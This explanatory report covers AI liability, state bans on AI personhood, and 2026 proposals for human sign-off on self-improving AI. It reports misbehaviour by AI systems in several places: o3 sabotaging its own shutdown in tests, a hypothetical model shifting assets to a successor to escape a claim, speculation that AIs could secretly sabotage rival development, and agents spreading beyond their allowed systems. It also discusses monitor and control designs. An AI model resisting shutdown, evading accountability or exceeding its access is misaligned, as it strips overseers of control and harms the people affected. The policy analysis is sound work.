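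The part about computing power is more promising. A court can't easily fine Lucy, because only Lucy has the key to the wallet, but the firm that rents out the server has an address and a bank account. The firm would need a way to tell Lucy from an ordinary customer. A reputation record might help, although a new agent with no record would look much like an honest start-up. The status itself is riskier. Lopez presents it partly as relief for companies that face unlimited liability for decisions they neither made nor controlled, which is close to the shield that Bryson and her colleagues warned about.

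*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a rival scheme that would make ownerless agents unable to operate. Nobody could register an agent without a clear owner. If an agent lost its owner, its credentials would expire, and every service that checked credentials would refuse it. That would stop Lucy from opening a bank account. Lucy would presumably turn to cryptocurrency and a server in a country with no such checks, which the scheme would do less to prevent.

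### American states that have ruled it out

According to *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?*, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 to forbid AI personhood, and four have passed.

| State | Status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Law since spring 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, but not among the four laws |
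| Ohio | House Bill 469 under consideration |
| South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Bills listed as pending in June 2026 |

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in late June, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had signed it. Most state legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions by late June, so some of the other bills listed as pending may already have lapsed. Ohio's bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it by the end of December.

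The sponsors' reasons include religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Some bills go beyond legal status. Ohio's bill declares that no AI system shall "be considered to possess consciousness", as quoted by the Institute for Family Studies (2026). A legislature can decide who may own property, but passing a law doesn't change whether a system is conscious.

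The bans on AI personhood may block less than their sponsors expect. The proposal for law-following AI requires only that AI systems have legal duties, and it takes no position on personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* notes that the laws do not address whether AI systems may run a company, which is already a legal person. Ohio's bill would partly close that gap by also denying AI systems any rights as managers or property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*.

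### Agent, culprit or useful defendant

Arguments about AI personhood often run together three claims:

- An AI system is an agent.
- It can deserve blame.
- Giving it legal duties would be useful.

The word "agent" is ambiguous. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person with their authority, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents in that sense. The relevant sense here is looser and means a system that pursues goals. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the example of a user who asks an AI system to organise a poetry reading. The system, rather than a human, picks the venue and decides whom to invite. They think the simplest description is that the AI decided, but that description doesn't settle the question of blame.

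Companies show that the third claim can hold without the second. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) explains how an organisation can be an agent. Suppose three directors agree to release a model only if its tests are reliable and the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Director | Tests reliable? | Risk acceptable? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
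| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise has majority support on the board, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The board can't act on all three votes, so it needs a procedure that keeps its positions consistent. If it votes only on the premises, it will release the model even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. That decision is attributable to the board but not to most of its members. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can have its own beliefs and aims, and that this requires nothing mysterious beyond the people in it.

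List and Pettit set further conditions for blaming a group. It must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. They think companies can meet these conditions, but other philosophers disagree. Courts hold companies liable for rent, taxes and damages even though this dispute is unresolved, sometimes under strict liability. These duties are useful because they compensate victims and give companies a reason to take care.

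A fine changes how a company behaves because people inside it want to keep the money. An AI system contains no such people, which weakens the comparison. A fine can affect its conduct only if losing money hinders something it is trying to do. Arbel and colleagues think this is enough, since a competent agent avoids what obstructs its goals. They have built an online simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour as legal penalties change. This is some evidence for their view, but reading about a penalty in a simulation is very different from facing real enforcement, where a court has to catch the system.

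One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Whichever AI system held the company's secret digital key could act for it and grant limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Every action would carry a digital signature, so a victim could trace it to the A-corp and then to its owners. The A-corp could not defend itself by arguing that a subordinate copy had exceeded its instructions, because the law would not recognise the copy as a separate party.

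An A-corp's owners would normally lose only what they had invested, unless they had caused the harm themselves or abused the arrangement. The old objection about the robot's fund therefore also applies here, and a legislature would have to decide how much money an A-corp must hold. Arbel and colleagues are open to making owners fully liable if limited liability works badly.

### When the wrongdoer has been replaced

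A penalty works only if it falls on the party that acted, or on another whose losses that party cares about. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. If each twin is content so long as one of them prospers, Anna will confess to everything and give Betty her savings before the court can seize them. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

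Self-improvement creates a similar problem over time. Model C, described earlier, closed difficult hospital cases to keep waiting times down, and two patients died as a result. Suppose a new law makes C itself answerable, and C holds a $5 million account that pays for its computing power. Before the families' claim reaches court, C trains a successor, D, which takes over its job and its account. D has new weights. It still tries to keep waiting times short, but it no longer tends to close cases and tries to fill every appointment slot instead. The law could attach liability to the weights, the assets or the operator.

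If liability follows the weights, the court can order somebody to delete C's stored files, but this costs D nothing and leaves the families without compensation. The rule is also easy to escape, because even a short training run alters many of the weights slightly. A looser rule would need a threshold for how much change makes a new model, and the EU's computing threshold is a poor guide to that. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly to give them less reason to resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues note that this will not work if the relevant agent is something other than the weights, such as a single conversation or a swarm. Following the weights does make sense for a recall, because if 300 other hospitals run copies of C, those copies probably share its fault.

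If liability follows the assets, the families can recover up to $5 million from D's account without proving that D is C. An A-corp would work this way. C could defeat the rule by moving the money before anyone sued.

If the operator is liable, the company that runs the system pays whichever model is in use, so it can't escape liability by retraining. The company can also change how it trains the next model. The rule fails if the operator is bankrupt or, as with Lucy, doesn't exist.

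| Liability follows | Who pays | How to escape | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nobody | Retrain the model | Recalling a faulty model and its copies |
| The assets | D, from the account | Move the money first | Compensation when no owner can pay |
| The operator | The company | Go bankrupt or disappear | Changing how people train and supervise models |

Company law has long faced this problem because companies also change their parts and hand over their business. In the United States, a firm that buys another's assets usually does not take on its debts. There are exceptions if the buyer agreed to take them on, the sale was really a merger, the buyer is merely the old firm under a new charter, or the seller was trying to cheat its creditors. The California Supreme Court added another in *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977). Ray had fallen from a defective ladder. The maker had sold its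 business and dissolved, and the buyer went on making the same ladders in the same factory under the same name. The court held that the buyer could be liable for a ladder it had not made, partly because the sale had left Ray with no useful claim against the maker.

A court could treat D in the same way. D took over C's work, customers and money. If there is no operator, the families have nobody else to claim against. The court would not need to decide how much of C survives in D. If C had emptied the account to avoid the claim, the rule against cheating creditors would apply.

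Blame is harder to pass on. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, through things such as memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. This connection comes in degrees. He imagined surgeons who put each half of a man's brain into a different body. The two survivors can't both be the original man, since they are two people, but it would be odd to say that he had died. Parfit also considered a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit thought the old man may no longer deserve punishment, because so little connects him with the youth who did it.

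On this view, D would deserve little of the blame C deserves, even if AI systems could deserve blame. A debt need not shrink in the same way. The prizewinner might still fairly owe the policeman his medical bills, and D's account can still owe the families the full amount.

Deterrence is different again, because it depends on how much C cared about what would happen to D. Suppose C's shortcut gains it *G*, a court will penalise it with probability *q*, the penalty is *F*, and C values its successor's money at a fraction *s* of its own. The penalty deters C if

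*q × s × F > G*

If the shortcut is worth $300,000 to C, the penalty is $2 million and the chance of being caught is one half, *s* has to exceed 0.3 for the penalty to deter C. If each generation is worth only 80% as much to C as the one before, because goals drift from one generation to the next, *s* is 0.33 after five generations and 0.26 after six. With a new generation every six months, a judgment after two and a half years would still deter C, but one after three years would not. Raising the penalty to $2.3 million would deter C over six generations. Deterring it over twelve would take $8.7 million, which is more than the account holds.

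The figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure *s*, but there is weak evidence that it varies. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that this was their only copy. The tests concerned identical copies, so they did not show whether a model would protect a successor with different goals. A company that expects to be in business in three years does not have this problem, which is a good reason to make the operator liable wherever there is one.

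### Whether an AI system would want a successor

The same quantity determines whether C would want to build D. Most accounts of recursive self-improvement assume that C would, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

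Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues instead that an AI system able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself, just as people do. He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors for how such a system would act. In his example, people reward a system for making paper clips, and it learns to care about bending metal. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster and learns to care about casting. It is an improvement by the standard of the rewards, but it is also a rival to the first system because it will use up all the metal.

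Salib thinks that whether a real system would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and making a successor share its goals. He thinks they will probably arrive in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved the third problem, which researchers call alignment. He therefore expects progress to level off for a time at roughly human ability, if AI systems get to decide. If alignment proved easy, AI systems could improve themselves without this danger, but people would probably have solved it too.

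Salib also thinks AI systems might cooperate to hold back from improving themselves, for instance by showing each other their code. They might stop people from building better models by corrupting data or adding bugs. He suggests that this could protect humanity from its own mistakes. An AI company that discovered the sabotage would find that an agent had secretly acted on a decision nobody had authorised it to make.

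One reply is that much self-improvement does not change a system's goals. A system could obtain faster chips, add a search tool or run short-lived copies of itself. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe, but argues that a large increase in speed might change a system's priorities, and that copies compete if each cares only about what it achieves itself. Another reply is that a system could improve itself in small steps and undo any that went wrong. Salib answered on the Alignment Forum, as petersalib, that the changed system would not want to go back because it would be protecting its new goals.

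Another reply is that a system that refuses to build a successor may be replaced anyway. If its developers plan to replace it within months, building a successor that shares half its goals is better for it than being replaced by a system that shares none. And if a few systems among many lack this fear, those few will do the improving.

Evidence since 2024 goes against the forecast of a plateau. By late 2026 Anthropic's models were leading a quarter of the company's research work, and METR found that progress was speeding up. But this is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because companies were choosing to build the next model and the AI systems were following instructions. Salib had allowed for people pushing ahead on their own, and he excluded systems that don't understand their own goals. His argument may become relevant if AI systems start choosing whether to build the next model.

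It also means that lawmakers could not rely on fines and on C's caution about building D at the same time. If C expects D to share few of its goals, *s* is low, so C has reason not to build D, but a fine on D hardly deters C. If C learns to make successors that fully share its goals, *s* approaches 1 and the fine works, but C no longer has a reason to hold back from building them.

### What the "self" is

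The argument so far assumes that C and D are the right things to count. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. He observes that today's AI agents are many instances of the same training, so a closed loop of them tends to repeat itself. Improvement needs a signal from a source such as a test, a grader or a person who notices that an idea has failed. What a system can do therefore depends partly on where people draw its boundary.

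What an AI system can answer for also depends on what counts as part of it. If the system is just one set of weights, it lasts only until the next training run. If it is defined by an account, as with an A-corp, it lasts until the money runs out. If it includes the models, the graders, the computers and the staff who choose what to try next, it can pay damages, change its methods and send someone to answer a judge's questions. At Anthropic or OpenAI, a system defined this broadly is the company itself, which already has legal personality.

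## Proposals of 2026 to keep human decisions in AI development

Courts can make a company pay for the harm its models do, but decisions about how fast to build the next model come before any harm occurs. In 2026, the company's own leadership almost always made those decisions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California's SB 53 has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. The law also doesn't require a company that identifies a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use to reduce it.

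In 2026, American legislators proposed bans that an official could lift and compulsory checks by outside verifiers. Researchers proposed a limit on the speed of AI development and a requirement for a human signature before each new generation of models. None of these proposals had become law by early December. They differ on who may decide to speed up AI development and on what happens if that person does nothing.

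### Bans that an official could lift

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, gave CNBC a summary of his planned Human Control Over AI Act in late September. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency created by the bill approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors inside each company would report directly to the agency.

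The bill would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and on anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. IT之家's *美议员提出重磅法案* (2026), a Chinese report on the CNBC story, adds that the bill would introduce strict liability.

Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and insurance would mean there was money to compensate them. An insurer that expects to pay claims also has a reason to ask questions before a model is released. The criminal penalties apply to deliberate acts, so prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone foresaw how a model would behave. These offences most obviously cover an engineer who switches off the logging. It is less clear that they would cover an executive who set a deadline nobody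 could meet with the logging on, so the engineer could become a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that should fall partly on the executive.

Stan had not seen the bill's text. The Office of Rep. Khanna's *Press Releases* (2026), which run to 24 November, announce several other bills but not this one, so Khanna had probably not introduced it by then.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting development and get its final approval before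 public release. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes the ban as permanent and the department as part of the Cabinet. MeriTalk dates the bill's introduction to 3 September, but the bill still had no number when its sponsors presented it on 23 September.

Lifting the permanent ban would take another act of Congress, but the pause would end once the department had issued its rules. The president chooses who runs a Cabinet department, and President Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A department under a president who believes this might write loose rules quickly.

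### Verifiers that the company hires

The FRONTIER Act would leave companies in charge of their own AI development but require the biggest ones to hire someone to check it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 in July with support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place its strictest duties on developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each would need a verifier licensed by a new official in the Department of Commerce. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems. It would report to the official and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

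The bill also covers companies' internal use of models, which most product law does not. Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. If that had counted as loss of control of a model, one of the bill's categories, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems. The report alone would not have stopped anything, but an official could have asked why OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July.

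Companies could still remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they would have to justify each redaction and send the official a complete copy. By contrast, no public official automatically saw what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

A weakness is that each company would choose its own verifier, and presumably pay it. Credit-rating agencies worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis, and gave high ratings to many bad mortgage securities. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the company ignored. That exception is fair, but it gives verifiers a reason to recommend many fixes, and a company could easily miss the important ones.

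The verifier judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard allows more risk as the expected benefits grow. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a model with expected benefits of $100 billion could carry almost a 10% chance of causing one, and a model with expected benefits of $200 billion could carry almost a 20% chance. Few people would accept those odds, and the people who would suffer the catastrophe may not be the ones who receive the benefits. A verifier might well be more cautious, but the standard doesn't require it.

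No company would need permission to speed up AI development. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use only if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing. A company that defied the order would owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $900 million over 90 days. That might deter a company, but the Secretary would first have to establish that danger was close, a burden similar to the one OpenAI's on-call staff faced on 27 June.

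### Limiting the speed itself

GovAI's September paper on a possible intelligence explosion recommends regulating the pace of progress directly. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They want auditors to work inside the leading companies, and companies to report how far they have automated research, how fast their models are improving, how they allocate research spending, and whether they use AI systems in high-stakes research decisions. The last item would be especially useful to a court trying to establish whether a person had made a particular decision. The paper also recommends "a speed limit on capabilities growth" and the ability to shut down dangerous experiments.

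A speed limit on AI development needs a number and a way to measure progress. Suppose a law allowed a company as much progress in a calendar year as it used to make in a year without much help from AI. A company moving at twice the old pace would reach the limit at the end of June. METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's pace allowed for a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. The company would have to stop in early October at 1.3, and at the end of April at 3. A company facing an extra five months of shutdown because of a disputed estimate would go to court.

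On 7 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would let the state's emergency services office cap the computing power companies devote to frontier research, delay the use of new models to automate research, and set a minimum share of computing power for reducing risk. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that these powers would be triggered by a finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems.

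One proposal would require companies to publish each month how they divided their computing power between research, risk reduction and customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. METR had been trying to check part of this at Anthropic when the company cancelled that part of the assessment.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 and expects it could seriously slow AI progress. He would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, and he still has that worry. A cap on computing power also wouldn't fully control the speed of progress, since companies could still find more efficient algorithms.

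California legislators introduced other bills on the same day. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators to large developers, so a company couldn't choose a lenient one. The emergency services office could suspend a model's training, use or release. State senator Jerry McNerney proposed a temporary pause on the development of self-improving AI.

Federal law might override some of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent verification or incident reporting, which would probably block much of AB 1. It does not list caps on computing power, though companies would no doubt argue that it covers them. Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but it was still a discussion draft when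 Newsweek described it.

### A signature for each generation

In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) describe a proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They argue that governance in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance has always assumed that people can understand the work, that they can keep up with it, and that someone is accountable for it. They say recursive self-improvement undermines all three assumptions.

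The claim about pace is too strong for finance. Nobody could follow Knight Capital's 1,500 trades a second, and regulators had already responded by requiring automatic limits. But people had built SMARS, Knight's order router, and could be asked about it, so the other two assumptions still held.

The Centre's proposal divides authority over automated research as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it |
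|---|---|
| How risky each kind of planned work is | Human researchers, before the project starts |
| Whether to make changes that are hard to reverse, such as to the next model's training or tests | Humans, after reading a written case |
| Whether to create or promote a successor | Always a human |
| Whether to stop a run | Any of the automated monitors, acting alone |
| Whether to restart it | A human on an external review panel |

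Routine work would go ahead at full speed. One monitor would come from a different AI developer and report to the external panel instead of the company. The panel would report to a government body and could bypass the company's board when doing so.

A run would therefore be easy to stop but hard to restart. Under this arrangement, no one at OpenAI could have restarted the hacking tests on 7 July without convincing somebody outside the company. There would also be more false alarms. If five monitors each stopped a run by mistake once in 100 days, the panel would review a mistaken stop about every 20 days. If nearly every stop it reviewed was a mistake, it might get into the habit of approving restarts.

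Ginns and colleagues report that in three of five hypothetical incidents, the structure stopped the AI's action before it took effect. This is encouraging, but they tested their own design on paper, and a company under pressure to release a model might behave differently.

The human decisions also take time. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 changes a day, 5% of them need sign-off, and each review takes 20 minutes. The 50 reviews take about 17 hours, which three people could manage if each can concentrate on such work for six hours a day. At eight times the volume, the 400 reviews take about 133 hours and need 23 people. If the company keeps only three reviewers, they have 2.7 minutes for each review.

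The company could also get back to 17 hours by reducing the share of changes that need sign-off from 5% to about 0.6%. It would be tempted to do this by reclassifying work as routine even if the work had become no safer, so who assigns the risk levels matters nearly as much as who signs off.

If a generation takes 60 days at the original volume, it involves 60,000 changes. A manager who spent a 40-hour week deciding whether to promote the new model would have 2.4 seconds for each change. In practice she would read a summary, which an AI system may well have written.

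A law could instead set a minimum time for each review. If the minimum were 20 minutes, a company with 17 hours of reviewers' time a day could approve only about 50 changes a day, however many its AI systems proposed. To go faster, it would have to hire and train more reviewers. Human sign-off would then also limit the pace of development, and an inspector could check compliance from timesheets without estimating how fast models were improving.

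The proposals give the decision to speed up to different people:

| Proposal | Who could allow faster development | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna's bill | A new federal agency | Self-improving models stay banned |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new department, except for superintelligence | Advanced development stays paused |
| FRONTIER Act | The company | Development continues |
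| GovAI's speed limit | Whoever sets the limit | Development continues up to the limit |
| SB 27 | The company, until the state office steps in | Development continues |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Human reviewers | Work stops at the next generation |

### Who has a right to a say

The all-affected principle in political theory is the modern version of a maxim from Roman law, that what touches all should be approved by all. Edward I of England cited the maxim when he summoned bishops to his parliament of 1295. The principle matters most for risks that people haven't chosen. Skiers choose to risk a broken leg, but the neighbours of a chemical plant don't choose the risk of an explosion, so planning authorities usually hear from them before anyone builds it. If faster AI development could cause a catastrophe, nearly everyone is exposed to the risk, and most of them own no shares in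 an AI company and can't move out of range. The companies answer mainly to investors and customers, so on this argument they have no mandate to decide for everyone else.

Some people in the industry agree, at least in general. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that technological acceleration must not outrun human control and the democratic process, as Newsweek reports. Casar objected to letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". In the week he and Sanders presented their bill, technology executives also urged the United Nations to act, according to Barrett, and AI Safety Connect and other civil society groups issued a statement on 24 September.

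The principle determines who should be heard but leaves the decision to them. A patient whose illness a better model might help cure is also affected, and a majority could vote to go faster. The principle also leaves open which public should vote. A model built in San Francisco could harm people in Nairobi, who elect neither the governor of California nor the American president. An international agreement would represent them better than a state emergency office, though only through their governments.

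Compulsory reporting of the kind GovAI recommends would help the public decide whether to accelerate AI development, whichever way it then chose. Trump's supporters could argue that acceleration already has a mandate, because he won an election and wants to win the AI race. The election did settle who holds office, but an election decides many questions at once, and voters can hardly approve a particular risk if the evidence about it is secret.

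### Rivals, lost benefits and unclear definitions

The usual argument against any restriction is that rivals abroad would carry on. Ginns and colleagues reject a moratorium for this reason. They think it would work only if every leading developer in every major country agreed and others could verify their compliance, and they see no prospect of such an agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international deal.

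That condition suits a permanent ban better than a short pause. Trump told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If the lead is eight months, a three-month pause would still leave five, or more if Chinese developers get part of their progress from studying American models. A long pause would use up the lead, which is why both federal bills also direct the government to seek international agreements. GovAI recommends developing in advance ways to verify such agreements. The same rivalry affects the Centre's own proposal, because a company that waits for signatures may fall behind one that doesn't.

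Delay would also slow progress in medicine and science. Casar replied that his bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, argue that control speeds up adoption. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". This is plausible for a hospital that won't buy software it can't switch off, but it doesn't apply to a ban. A better defence of a ban is that most benefits would still arrive, though later, while nobody could undo a large enough catastrophe. But some patients would die waiting, so the case for a pause depends on how large the risk is and how much a pause would reduce it.

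Legislators also have to define what they are restricting. Khanna's summary covers models that recursively improve themselves. A narrow reading would leave it legal for model A to train model B with staff approving the result, because neither model changes itself. A broad reading could ban a coding assistant that fixes a bug in training software. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions, and some models already on sale might qualify. Ginns and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as a process without human involvement, so a company could avoid the label by having someone click "approve".

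Legislators could avoid the term and regulate acts that an inspector can check, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting a new model work on its successor. SB 27 does this by letting the state delay the internal use of a new model for automated research. Such rules will miss some dangerous work and cover some harmless work, as the EU's computing threshold does, but companies would know when the rules applied.

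### Company data and routine approval

A regulator mostly knows what companies tell it. Embedded auditors would help because they can notice things nobody thought to report. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to staff and records on request, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Verifiers would have to disclose any material limit on what they could examine. METR also disclosed such limits, but no one had to answer its questions. Even a regulator with full access has to know which records to request, and a company's staff will usually know that first. AB 1 would strengthen protection for employees who speak up, which might matter more than another right of inspection.

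Approval can also become routine. The American court that authorises surveillance of suspected foreign agents approved more than 99% of the applications it received in its first three decades. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Its defenders replied that officials revised or withdrew weak applications before the judges ruled on them. The approval rate alone can't show who was right. Similarly, if a reviewer approved 99 of every 100 changes to an AI model, that rate alone wouldn't show whether the review was a formality.

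Airport security software sometimes inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to check whether the screener notices. An AI company's outside panel could test reviewers the same way, by slipping two bad changes into the 50 they see each day. After a month of working days, it would have about 40 results. A team that caught 38 would be doing its job, but one that caught only 12 would need more time, more people or fewer changes to review. The test would show whether reviewers were still reading the changes, but not whether they could recognise a kind of fault nobody had thought of.

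### Slow laws and fast models

Federal bills lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by the end of its two-year term. The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes in the last weeks of this Congress. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* describes Congress as seemingly unable to compromise on the subject.

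If Congress passed the same text on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have 180 days, until late August, to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier got its licence three months later, companies would have until late November 2028 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until May 2029, almost 27 months after the law passed. At twice the old pace, AI would have made about four and a half years' worth of progress by then, and a company that built a generation every 60 days would have built 13. Everyone could act before the deadlines, but companies that dislike inspection would have little reason to.

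California may be quicker. The main part of its legislative session starts on 4 January, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 13 months after Becker introduced SB 27. If two-thirds of both houses voted for it, the bill could take effect immediately. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both SB 27 and AB 1, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stresses how uncertain this is. If he is right, an ordinary bill could take effect too late. This pace is normal for technical regulation. The FDA took more than five years to get from proposing change plans for medical devices to issuing final guidance for AI.

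Supporters of the FRONTIER Act favour leaving technical details out of the statute. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, wants competing verifiers to keep improving their methods, because AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". Congress would then have to act only once, but unelected verifiers would make many of the important judgements. SB 27 would delegate to a state office under an elected governor. That office would have a somewhat stronger democratic mandate, but perhaps less expertise.

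*Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026) compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. Most neutrons in a reactor appear the instant an atom splits, but a small share, fewer than one in a hundred, emerge seconds or minutes later. Operators run the reactor so that the chain reaction needs these late neutrons, which makes its power change slowly enough to control. Pesce argues that self-improvement is governable only because certain delays slow it to a pace at which human institutions can act, and that those delays are eroding. A compulsory sign-off between generations of AI systems would restore one of them.

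Slow official decisions delay a company that needs approval to proceed, but they leave other people exposed to risk if work continues until someone intervenes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who would then have to decide whether to issue an order. By comparison, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's machines in less than 13 hours.
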